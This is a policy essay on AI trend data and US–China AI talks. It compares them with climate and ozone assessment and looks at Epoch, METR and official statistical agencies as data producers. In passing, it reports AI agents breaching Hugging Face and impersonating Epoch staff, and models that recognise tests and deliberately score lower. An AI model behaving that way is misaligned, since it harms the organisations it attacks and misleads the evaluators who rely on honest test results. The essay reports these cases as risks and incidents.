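The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Their officials held the first session in September as part of trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

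President Xi then visited Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote on 25 September that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. The next day, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November.

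*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Without a definition, each side could honestly decide that its own problem did not qualify. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also said that the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US published its rule on Chinese companies renting compute abroad. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and the main AI result Bessent announced afterwards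 was about military decisions.

Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

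Trump and Xi may both know exactly what they agreed, but everyone else can treat only the overlap between their two accounts as common knowledge, and that overlap is vague. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. President Biden's 2024 agreement with Xi was narrower but much clearer, since it kept the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

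Neither government has publicly tied any of these commitments to a compute figure, a benchmark score or another published series. The promise about military decisions contains no quantity, so trend data could not be used to check it. American officials compare the two countries in general terms that give Beijing no figure to check or dispute. Trump told Fox News that the US was leading in AI "by a lot", and Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

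Shared testing methods would change this more than any other item on the agenda. If both countries ran the same tests on their own models, their results would be comparable even if exchanged privately.

### Whether states trust only their own intelligence

One objection is that public data is irrelevant to agreement between states because governments believe their own intelligence agencies, and the evidence from AI so far mostly supports this objection. The White House adviser who accused Moonshot AI of using banned chips, for example, cited American intelligence. Former officials told Chow that the AI talks are valuable partly because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, so they see the talks partly as another way to gather intelligence. China also has an obvious reason to distrust an American nonprofit such as Epoch.

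States can use public data even if they don't trust it more than their own. A government that accuses a rival based on secret evidence must either reveal its sources or ask others to take its word. If a public estimate roughly matches what it knows, the government can cite that estimate instead and protect its sources. Smaller countries, which may have no good intelligence on data centres, can then judge the accusation for themselves.

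Public research can also correct errors in classified estimates. The dispute over Soviet nuclear test yields was partly about how American agencies interpreted their readings, and outside scientists could join it because the seismology was open. A classified estimate of China's compute stock could contain a similar mistake that nobody outside the agency would see.

The reply to the sceptic is weakest when public and secret figures conflict, because a government will almost certainly act on its own figures. A public estimate is then useful only if it prompts officials to check their work. The clearest evidence against the sceptic would be a negotiator who presented a published estimate in talks, or a government that changed its position because of one. There is no publicly known example of either in the US–China talks on AI.

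## Climate records and the IPCC as a model

Climate negotiators have worked from shared public figures for more than thirty years. This is why people often propose an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the world's governments. The IPCC relies on scientists' measurements of the atmosphere and governments' reports of their countries' emissions. AI has some version of assessment, measurement and government reporting, though the last barely exists.

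### The carbon dioxide record

In the 1950s the chemist Charles David Keeling found that air far from forests and cities always contained almost the same amount of carbon dioxide, about 310 parts per million (ppm). Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* explains that earlier methods had been too inaccurate to show this. In March 1958 he began regular measurements on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research project, funded them, according to *First reading of the Keeling Curve* (2020). Within a year or two he had shown that the carbon dioxide level falls and recovers each year as northern plants grow and decay, and that it also rises from one year to the next. The level was about 378 ppm in 2005 and has since passed 425.

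Roger Revelle, who recruited Keeling to Scripps, would have preferred large surveys every ten years or so. Scripps now argues that with such a sparse record, people could have questioned whether the later measurements were as reliable as the earlier ones, or whether the rise was due to chance.

The record nearly ended several times. Congressional budget cuts shut the programme down for a time in 1964. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials at two federal agencies tried to move all carbon dioxide measurement to one of them, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The Department of Energy rescued the programme, but its funders at one point demanded two new discoveries a year. Keeling's son Ralph took over in 2005. KPBS (2013) reported that he was still writing the same kind of grant proposals as his father, and that year Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling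 Curve" CO2 Measurements* quoted him as saying that things had "never been this dire".

Monroe notes in *The History of the Keeling Curve* that NOAA has its own instrument on Mauna Loa. NOAA also runs a larger network that overlaps with the 13 Scripps sites, so each team can catch the other's mistakes. The elder Keeling defended this duplication by arguing that NOAA's programme might run into trouble too. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a budget that would have closed NOAA's Mauna Loa observatory, so his worry was reasonable.

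Most of the AI series have no such backup. No second organisation repeats METR's time-horizon measurements with its own tasks, and those measurements became unreliable above 16 hours just as the models were improving fastest. A one-year gap in an AI series probably loses more information than a ten-year gap would have at Mauna Loa.

### Weather data and national inventories

Weather services supply much of the rest of the climate record, including temperatures. Governments share these readings because nobody can forecast the weather a week ahead from one country's observations. For that reason, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged weather data throughout the Cold War. AI companies have no similar reason to share. OpenAI presumably wants to know how many chips Google has, but it can train its next model without knowing.

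The atmosphere mixes everyone's emissions together, so the Mauna Loa record shows the world's total effect and not who caused it. Scripps reports that the whole curve fits a simple assumption, that 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stays in the air. For individual countries, negotiators rely on national inventories, which the UN climate convention of 1992 requires governments to compile. The basic calculation is

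emissions = amount of an activity × emissions per unit of it

A tonne of typical coal releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a country that burns 10 million tonnes of coal reports about 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The IPCC publishes manuals for these calculations so that countries count in the same way. Rich countries report every year, and teams of foreign experts review the results. Poorer countries used to report much less often. China, for example, submitted its inventory for 1994 in 2004 and its next one, for 2005, in 2012. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires nearly every country to report every two years, with the first report due at the end of 2024.

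Emissions inventories can be wrong by a lot. In 2015 Chinese statisticians raised their own figures for the country's recent coal use by as much as 17% a year. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement about a month later, which suggests that large corrections to the data need not prevent a deal.

No treaty requires governments to report their AI compute. China publishes a national total, the United States does not, and the EU collects figures for individual models but keeps them confidential. There is also no common manual for counting compute, so companies and regulators can disagree about whether to include the compute used to make synthetic data.

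Such a manual would be cheap to produce, and governments could agree on one long before they agreed to report anything. The IPCC published its first inventory guidelines by 1995, two years before governments accepted binding targets at Kyoto.

### How the IPCC writes a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, 195 of them for most of its recent history, and it does no research of its own. A report takes several years:

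1. Experts draft an outline, and the governments approve it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. Scientists whom the governments have elected to lead the IPCC then choose a team for each chapter.
3. The authors, whom the IPCC does not pay, write a first draft from published research, and outside experts comment on it.
4. Governments and experts comment on a second draft. The authors have to respond to every comment, and review editors check that they do.
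5. Governments meet the authors and approve a short summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters.
6. Governments accept the full report without negotiating its wording.

For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications and dealt with 78,007 comments.

Authors also have to use fixed terms for uncertainty. They rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. When they can estimate a probability, they use terms with set numerical meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66%. Readers can therefore follow how one finding grew firmer over a quarter of a century.

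| Year | The IPCC's finding on human influence on the climate |
|---|---|
| 1995 | "Discernible" |
| 2001 | Likely the cause of most recent warming (at least 66%) |
| 2007 | Very likely (at least 90%) |
| 2013 | Extremely likely the dominant cause (at least 95%) |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet |

Line-by-line approval gives governments a chance to weaken the text. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the 1995 finding, and delegates settled on "discernible" after a long argument over which adjective to use. In 2014, governments removed charts from a summary because the charts grouped countries' emissions by income. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

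But a government that has approved every line of the summary in front of the others cannot easily dispute the science when negotiations start. The summary is about as close to common knowledge as a document on a complicated subject can be.

### What this did for climate agreements

The contribution of each kind of work is fairly easy to trace. Keeling's curve helped launch the research programme on carbon dioxide and climate in the early 1970s. Emissions inventories made targets possible, since the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set them as percentages of each country's emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The IPCC's first assessment came out in 1990, and the UN opened negotiations on a climate convention that December. The clearest case is from 2018, when the IPCC reported, at governments' request, that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would mean cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by about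 2050. Dozens of governments have since adopted that date as a target.

Annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025. Canada had a good emissions inventory, which showed that it would miss its Kyoto Protocol target by a wide margin, and it withdrew from the protocol. The United States, whose delegates had helped approve the IPCC's summaries for decades, never ratified the protocol, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from both the climate convention and the IPCC.

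By the late 1990s most of the argument was about who should pay to cut emissions. Each country bears the full cost of its own cuts but gets only a share of the benefit, and better measurement does not change that. Emissions might have risen faster without the IPCC, but nobody can show by how much. The EU has cut its emissions by more than a third since 1990, although part of that cut came from the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe.

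The climate case is discouraging for anyone who expects AI data to produce restraint. Climate data was far better than anything available on AI, and it mostly produced agreement about the problem and a set of units for stating promises.

### Why the ozone treaty went further

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, shows what regular assessment can do in better conditions. The ozone layer shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and the treaty limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It counted them in a shared unit, much like H100-equivalents, that weights each gas by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11. A tonne of CFC-113, for example, counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11.

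The protocol also requires its members to review the limits at least every four years, using assessments by expert panels. Members can then adjust the limits for gases the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds all members without further ratification.

| Meeting | Limit on the main CFCs for developed countries |
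|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Cut by half by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 |

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission decide when to change the Act's compute threshold, which has not changed since December 2023. A fixed review date, with an expert report due beforehand, might have forced a decision.

Scientists also used public measurements to catch a violation of the ozone treaty. No country was supposed to make CFC-11 after 2010, but in 2018 scientists at NOAA and elsewhere reported that emissions of the gas had been rising since about 2012. A year later, researchers using instruments in South Korea and Japan traced around half of the increase to eastern China. Although this estimate came from outside and counted against it, China inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The researchers could measure the gas from abroad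 because it drifts across borders, but data centres release nothing comparable.

The treaty also succeeded for reasons besides assessment. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop affordable substitutes. American officials had calculated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if other countries did nothing. One of the expert panels covered technology, and its members, many from industry, told governments which uses of CFCs already had a replacement.

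AI production is concentrated, as the production of ozone-depleting chemicals was. American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the world's 107 notable AI models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Unlike those chemicals, however, frontier models have no harmless substitute. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that a company pays for its own safety measures while the benefits go to everyone.

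### Two scientific assessments of AI

Two international bodies now assess research on AI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other.

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the first full edition, by 96 experts, followed in January 2025. An update that October covered advances in capability. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). An advisory panel included one representative each from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report covers only general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to reduce them.

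According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who come from every region and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The panel covers the benefits of AI as well as its risks, and must report every year without recommending particular policies. It may not consider military uses, which excludes the only AI subject on which Trump and Xi announced an understanding in November.

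| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in choosing people | Nominate authors | Nominate advisers | Appoint members |
| Governments' role in the text | Approve the summary line by line | Advise | None |
| Pace | A full cycle every five to eight years | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with short briefs |

The UN panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel has also issued two briefs, in September and November. The first covered the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the brief's conclusion that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred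 together outside a laboratory. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* describes the second, which found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, and that counts of compute and models give only partial information.

Neither body lets governments edit its text, so diplomats have less influence over their findings than over the IPCC's summaries. But this also means no government has committed itself to those findings.

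The preliminary report is also less precise about uncertainty. Its executive summary warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". An IPCC author would have to attach a confidence rating to such a finding. Without one, readers can take "may" to mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

### How far the assessments rely on nonprofits

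The panel adapted all three data charts in its preliminary report from Epoch AI. They show benchmark scores, Epoch's capability index next to METR's time horizons, and the spending and revenue of large companies. The *International AI Safety Report* also uses Epoch's compute estimates and METR's time horizons.

The panel has members from the United States, China and Russia, and they put their names to a report built partly on an American nonprofit's charts. This is modest evidence that people from rival countries can accept the same figures, but members do not speak for their governments and do not have to endorse every point.

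Relying on one source also means inheriting its problems. In the main text, the panel correctly states that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, but in a chart caption it gives the country "close to 75%" of global capacity. The Council of Economic Advisers also treated the share of known clusters as a global share. Another chart shows scores on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of hard mathematics problems, up to the spring of 2026. Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems and released a corrected version that June, so the chart's scores almost certainly come from the flawed version.

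Climate science has better protection against this. Several groups maintain separate records of the Earth's temperature. Around 2010, Richard Muller, a physicist who doubted those records, led a new analysis, partly funded by a foundation of the oil and gas billionaire Charles Koch. He found nearly the same warming as the other groups and said so publicly. AI trend data could use a similar check, ideally by a researcher who distrusts Epoch and re-estimates the training compute of, say, 50 models without looking at Epoch's estimates.

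### Where the comparison breaks down

**Speed.** The IPCC's last full cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. In six years the amount of carbon dioxide in the air grows by about 4%, so a six-year-old report is still a decent guide. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would grow by

5⁶ ≈ 15,600 times

The panel calls this an evidence dilemma, because by the time good evidence exists it may be too late to act on it. But its own record suggests that speed is a manageable problem. It produced its first report about three months after its first meeting and its Hugging Face brief about two months after the attack. It gave up review to work this quickly. It describes wider consultation with outside experts as a later step, and it released the brief unedited.

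Anyone with a good enough instrument can measure the air, so university scientists could reach the same conclusions about global warming as the oil companies that studied it privately for decades and kept quiet about some of what they found. In AI, the panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025 and that government experts mostly see the test results developers choose to share. An AI assessment is therefore limited to the evidence that developers and others release.

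**No unit of danger.** Climate scientists can convert emissions into warming with a simple rule. The IPCC's best estimate is about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a year of fossil fuel emissions at the current rate adds

0.45 × 38 / 1,000 ≈ 0.017 °C

Nobody can convert FLOP or time horizons to harm in this way. But in the 1992 convention, governments only promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and they did not formally agree on 2 °C as the limit until 2010. That limit was a political choice informed by science. Governments could choose a limit for AI in the same way, but they would know much less about what would happen above or below it.

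Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on the kind of problems in a published benchmark, whereas publishing the carbon dioxide level does not change it. The panel warns that models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and that some can recognise a test and score lower on purpose. These problems affect capability measures most. Epoch's hardware data is closer to Keeling's curve than any benchmark is, because chips, buildings and electricity are physical, but it measures something further from what people worry about.

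### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

In 2018, France and Canada announced an international panel on AI modeled on the IPCC. The United States was wary of the idea, and the panel started work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, a looser group that later merged its work with the OECD's. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a global panel on AI like the IPCC. A month later, Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt, Dario Amodei and four others proposed an International Panel on AI Safety to regularly and independently assess the state of AI and its risks. The UN panel is the closest existing body to these proposals.

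The best argument for a global panel is that most governments cannot do this work themselves. The UN panel reports that even advanced economies mostly lack the technical staff, and that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. A shared assessment gives officials in small countries something to cite besides briefings from companies or larger countries.

Critics of the idea object that consensus is slow and tends towards bland wording, and that politicians can use a pending report as a reason to wait. The two existing bodies have partly avoided slowness and bland wording by keeping governments away from the text, but political delay is harder to rule out.

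The more serious objection is that the IPCC had thousands of independent studies to assess, while an AI panel has only a few nonprofits' estimates and whatever companies publish. The mandate of the UN's AI panel is to analyse existing research, which gives it no right to see developers' records. Under those conditions, another assessment would mostly repeat the same estimates with more official standing.

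Better observation and national reporting would help more. The UN panel could start by publishing a standard method for counting a country's AI chips, as the IPCC did for emissions. The United States and China could then each report a total for a single year. If either refused, negotiators would learn that it was unwilling to share even one year's total, which no assessment could have shown.

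## Statistical agencies and nonprofits as producers

A government that agreed to report its country's AI compute would need an organisation to measure it. Statistical agencies do this for prices and jobs, but nonprofits have most of the experience doing it for AI.

### What a producer needs

The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) is the usual standard for public statistics. European statisticians had adopted its ten principles in 1991. Five of the seven criteria that matter most for AI trend data have a clear basis in the text.

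| Criterion | Basis in the UN principles |
|---|---|
| Independence | Agencies choose their methods on strictly professional grounds and publish impartially |
| Technical skill | Those grounds include scientific principles |
| Openness of method | Agencies explain their sources, methods and procedures |
| Speed | Agencies weigh timeliness against quality, cost and the burden on respondents |
| Confidentiality | Agencies keep data on individual people and companies secret and use it only for statistics |
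| Power to compel answers | None, since national laws provide it |
| Continuity | None |

Later guidelines partly fill the gap on continuity. The United Nations Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* says they advise governments to safeguard agencies' independence and give them sufficient and stable resources. There is no penalty for violating the principles or the guidelines, and a nonprofit can follow most of them voluntarily.

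### The Census Bureau's survey of businesses

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023, in a survey it runs every two weeks. At first it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In November 2025 it changed the question to cover use in any business function.

| Date | Question | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
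| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | about 18% |
| July 2026 | Any business function | 22% |

A chart that joined the two series would show AI use almost doubling in two months, mostly because the wording of the question changed. A factory that used AI only to write its advertisements could truthfully have answered no in September and yes in November.

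Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, explains why neither question is simply right. One business may need AI to make what it sells while another uses it only to automate customer service, and both "use" AI in some sense.

Rescaling the old series by a single factor does not solve the problem, because the jump differs so much between industries. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, found that reported use rose at the break by 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. Multiplying every old figure by 1.8 would overstate past use in professional services and understate it in manufacturing. The usual remedy is to ask part of the sample the old question for a few more rounds, which gives a separate conversion for each industry.

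Each series is useful on its own. The share of businesses using AI rose 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025 on the old question, and about 4 points in eight months on the new one. Unchanged wording also lets anyone check businesses' predictions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that businesses surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected use to reach 22% within six months, and the survey found 22% in July.

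The Bureau can require businesses by law to answer some of its surveys, including the economic census it conducts every five years, but this one is voluntary. Each round goes to about 200,000 businesses, and about 20,000, or one in ten, replied to each of the last four rounds of 2025. The Bureau can correct for differences in size and industry between businesses that reply and those that don't, but it can't easily tell whether businesses enthusiastic about AI are more likely to reply.

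Other surveys get much higher figures. In November 2025, a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives found that firms using AI employed 78% of the labour force. Allen attributes most of the difference to firm size, because large firms use AI more and the Atlanta figure gives them more weight. But in the Census working paper, weighting the results by employment raises them only from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap, so question wording and the choice of respondents probably matter more than Allen suggests. Allen also notes that senior leaders may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

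The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* publishes new results every two weeks, which is fast for official statistics, but changing its questions takes much longer and needs approval from the White House budget office. According to a filing for the survey, the office approved a planned set of extra AI questions in May 2025 on condition that the Bureau test the wording and submit a final version. Businesses began answering them in November. If the training compute of frontier models grew fivefold a year, it would have grown about 2.2-fold in those six months.

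The Bureau is good at surveying businesses, but testing AI models and estimating their compute take different skills, and it would struggle to hire people who have them. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which reproduces METR's tax filing, METR paid three technical staff more than $215,000 each in 2024. The maximum on the general federal pay scale was about $192,000, and AI companies pay far more than either.

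### Political pressure on official figures

On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the US employment figures. A few hours earlier, the Bureau had reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump claimed without evidence that the figures had been rigged to make him look bad.

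Such revisions are routine because many employers answer the survey late. The commissioner does not calculate the figures and sees them only after the staff have finished. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, condemned the dismissal.

There is no public evidence that the Bureau's staff changed their methods afterwards, but trust suffered because a reader of a strong jobs report can now wonder whether the next commissioner feared for their job. An official count of AI compute would face the same pressure. A president who has told voters that the US is far ahead of China would not welcome a total that showed the gap closing.

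Official series can also be interrupted. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, the Bureau did not conduct its October household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month.

Still, the dismissal is only a partial argument for nonprofits. The law protects a statistical agency's budget and mandate to some extent, and when the president interfered, former officials and the press noticed immediately. A donor who declined to renew a grant would attract much less attention.

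### A government body that tests models

The UK AI Security Institute has features of both statistical agencies and nonprofits. It is part of a government department, but it tests models itself and hires researchers from AI companies and universities at well above normal civil service pay. In its first report on trends, in December 2025, the institute drew on tests of more than 30 models to estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete without help, measured by the time a human expert needs, was doubling about every eight months.

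The UK AI Security Institute's early access to models depends on companies' cooperation, since no law requires them to provide it. The institute publishes its results as research rather than official statistics, and mostly reports overall trends without the underlying data, so outsiders cannot recalculate them as they can with METR's. Ministers also set its remit. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Nobody has accused ministers of changing its results, but the change in remit could have ended a data series on bias.

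### Who pays for Epoch and METR

| | Epoch AI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $10.3 million (2025) | $13.6 million (2024) |
| Spending | $5 million (2025) | $8.2 million (2024) |
| Main donors | Coefficient Giving | Several foundations and individuals |
| AI companies | Paid projects | Free use of models |
| Governments | Paid projects, including for the UK and the EU | UK grant and EU contract |

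In 2022 Epoch AI had a staff of 13, many of them part-time, and a single grant of $1.96 million from what is now Coefficient Giving. By 2025 it had 21 full-time staff but still depended on the same foundation. The donations listed on Epoch's funding page add up to about $50 million since 2022, of which Coefficient gave $47.8 million, or 96%. Nearly half of Coefficient's total came from a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025.

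Coefficient's funding of Epoch AI helps continuity but weakens independence. No published evidence suggests that Coefficient has tried to influence an estimate, but a donor can influence a data series by choosing what to fund. Coefficient gave $2.74 million for data-centre tracking in March 2026, two months after Epoch appealed for money to cover China. *Our latest work* records that in November Epoch published an estimate putting the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

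Epoch and METR are also less independent of each other than two national statistical offices would be. METR paid Epoch to develop a software engineering benchmark in 2025, and Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have supported both. In January 2026, Epoch's four-person board included Ajeya Cotra, who is now on METR's technical staff. These ties are not improper, but if Epoch's capability index and METR's time horizons agree, a sceptic will want a check from another source.

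### Epoch's work for AI companies

Epoch has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including testing some of their models. It prefers projects with public results and clients who make important decisions about AI, and it insists on full editorial independence over anything publishable.

Epoch AI publishes the size of most of its donations but not of its contracts. The 2025 donations with published amounts total almost $10 million. If they are all part of the $10.3 million it raised that year, its 13 paid projects and other donors brought in only about $350,000. That seems too little, so the two totals probably cover different things. If Epoch published its income from each company, readers could see how much it depends on each one.

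Statistical agencies try to release figures to everyone at the same time, because early access to a market-moving number is worth money. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* offers clients answers within 24 hours for a retainer, as well as monitoring of data centres that are not in the public database. Its past and current clients include investment firms. Most of this work is ordinary consulting, but an investor might learn about a large new site before the public does.

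Epoch also invests part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that the gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, and the stocks are part of a diversified portfolio, but they create a conflict of interest because Epoch publishes quarterly estimates of chip sales. It would be better off without them and would lose little by giving them up.

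### The dispute over FrontierMath

The most serious argument about Epoch's independence was over its FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch released the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. That day, OpenAI said o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2%.

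In January 2025, critics objected to this secrecy and to OpenAI's access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them, but outsiders could not check this.

Epoch said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors, and it began withholding some answers from OpenAI and running its own tests. In Epoch's April 2025 test, the publicly released o3 solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3 with more computing power, and Epoch used a larger and newer set of problems, so the result does not show that OpenAI cheated. But the public had based its first impression of o3 on a figure that only OpenAI could produce.

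Withheld answers are a reasonable safeguard, although a weak one for small benchmarks. FrontierMath's hardest tier has 50 problems. Two are public and Epoch withholds 20, which leaves 28 whose answers OpenAI may have. If a model solves about half of each group, chance alone often produces a gap of 15 percentage points between them. The gap would have to reach about 29 points before it was clear evidence that the model had seen the answers:

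2 × √(0.25/28 + 0.25/20) ≈ 0.29

OpenAI is still a client for FrontierMath. Epoch's list of engagements for 2026 includes an audit of the benchmark's data for OpenAI, and Epoch corrected the benchmark that same year. An audit is useful whoever pays for it, but a competing company might reasonably ask to see it.

Epoch has lost people to industry as well, most visibly in 2025, when three researchers left to found Mechanize.

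### METR's rules

METR takes no money from AI companies. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Elizabeth Barnes explained an earlier policy that allowed donations from individual employees of those companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of METR's funding. METR can no longer accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It received its first large institutional grant in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative run by the conference organisation TED.

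METR uses a significant amount of free computing from AI companies, which give it access to their models for evaluations and its own research. A company that disliked a result could make the next one slower and more expensive to obtain. METR discloses the arrangement but not how much the free computing is worth. Paying market prices, at least for the computing used in published measurements, would remove the most awkward part of the arrangement, but the companies would still control access to unreleased models.

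The other constraint, according to Barnes, is that METR needs people who could otherwise work at the companies it assesses, so it has to compete with those companies on pay. Refusing their money makes this harder. Epoch has taken company money and lost more credibility defending itself, so METR's choice looks better for an organisation that mainly produces judgements about the companies.

### Protecting the data

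Census Bureau employees who reveal a company's answers can go to prison for up to five years. A nonprofit can offer companies only its contracts, its own rules and its reputation as assurance that it will keep their information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they use codenames for it.

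Both nonprofits have recently had security incidents. In October 2026, AI agents in another organisation's test probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. Epoch reported three such events in November and said that no private data had been accessed. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents, including the theft in March of a key for using public AI models, and believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

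The harm could have been worse than a leak, because someone able to quietly alter a public database could change figures that appear in government reports. Dated copies held by other organisations would make such changes easier to detect, and Epoch's open licence already allows anyone to keep them. A producer that held companies' confidential returns would be a much more attractive target, and METR and Epoch would probably need far stronger security before anyone should ask them to hold such data.

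### Combining the two

Governments could fund nonprofits without choosing what they publish. The UK AI Security Institute already does this on a small scale as one of METR's funders. Epoch's 2025 spending and METR's 2024 spending total about $13 million, so ten governments could cover both for about $1.3 million a year each. Grants of five years or more, awarded by an independent panel, would end the dependence on a single donor and give their data series a better chance of lasting. But each government would have an incentive to let the others pay, and public money would not give either organisation access to companies' records.

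A statistical agency could instead adopt a private series. The UN principles allow agencies to use any type of source, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has used J.D. Power data for new-car prices in its consumer price index since 2022. An agency that adopted Epoch's chip estimates would have to check the method, announce release dates in advance and explain every revision. The principles would also entitle it to comment on misuse, for example when officials present a share of known computing clusters as a share of all clusters. Adoption would help most with openness and with correcting errors after publication. But it would not remove the errors in the estimates, and it would give them official standing. The agency would also gain little continuity if it depended on a contract that Epoch could end.

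Mandatory company reports would improve accuracy the most. Companies would report their chips and training compute to a statistical agency, which would publish only totals. The US Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 rule would also have required reports, but to officials who control exports. A statistical agency could promise never to use a report against the company that filed it, which would give companies less reason to lie. Under that promise, regulators could not use the reports to catch a company breaking the law, so they would need a separate reporting requirement.

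Publishing totals is also harder when a few companies dominate. Suppose four companies used 50, 40, 4 and 2 units of compute for training, and the agency published the total of 96. The second-largest company could subtract its own 40 and learn that its main rival used at most 56, which is within 12% of the truth. Agencies often use a test called the p% rule to prevent this. They withhold a total if

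total − largest − second largest < p% × largest

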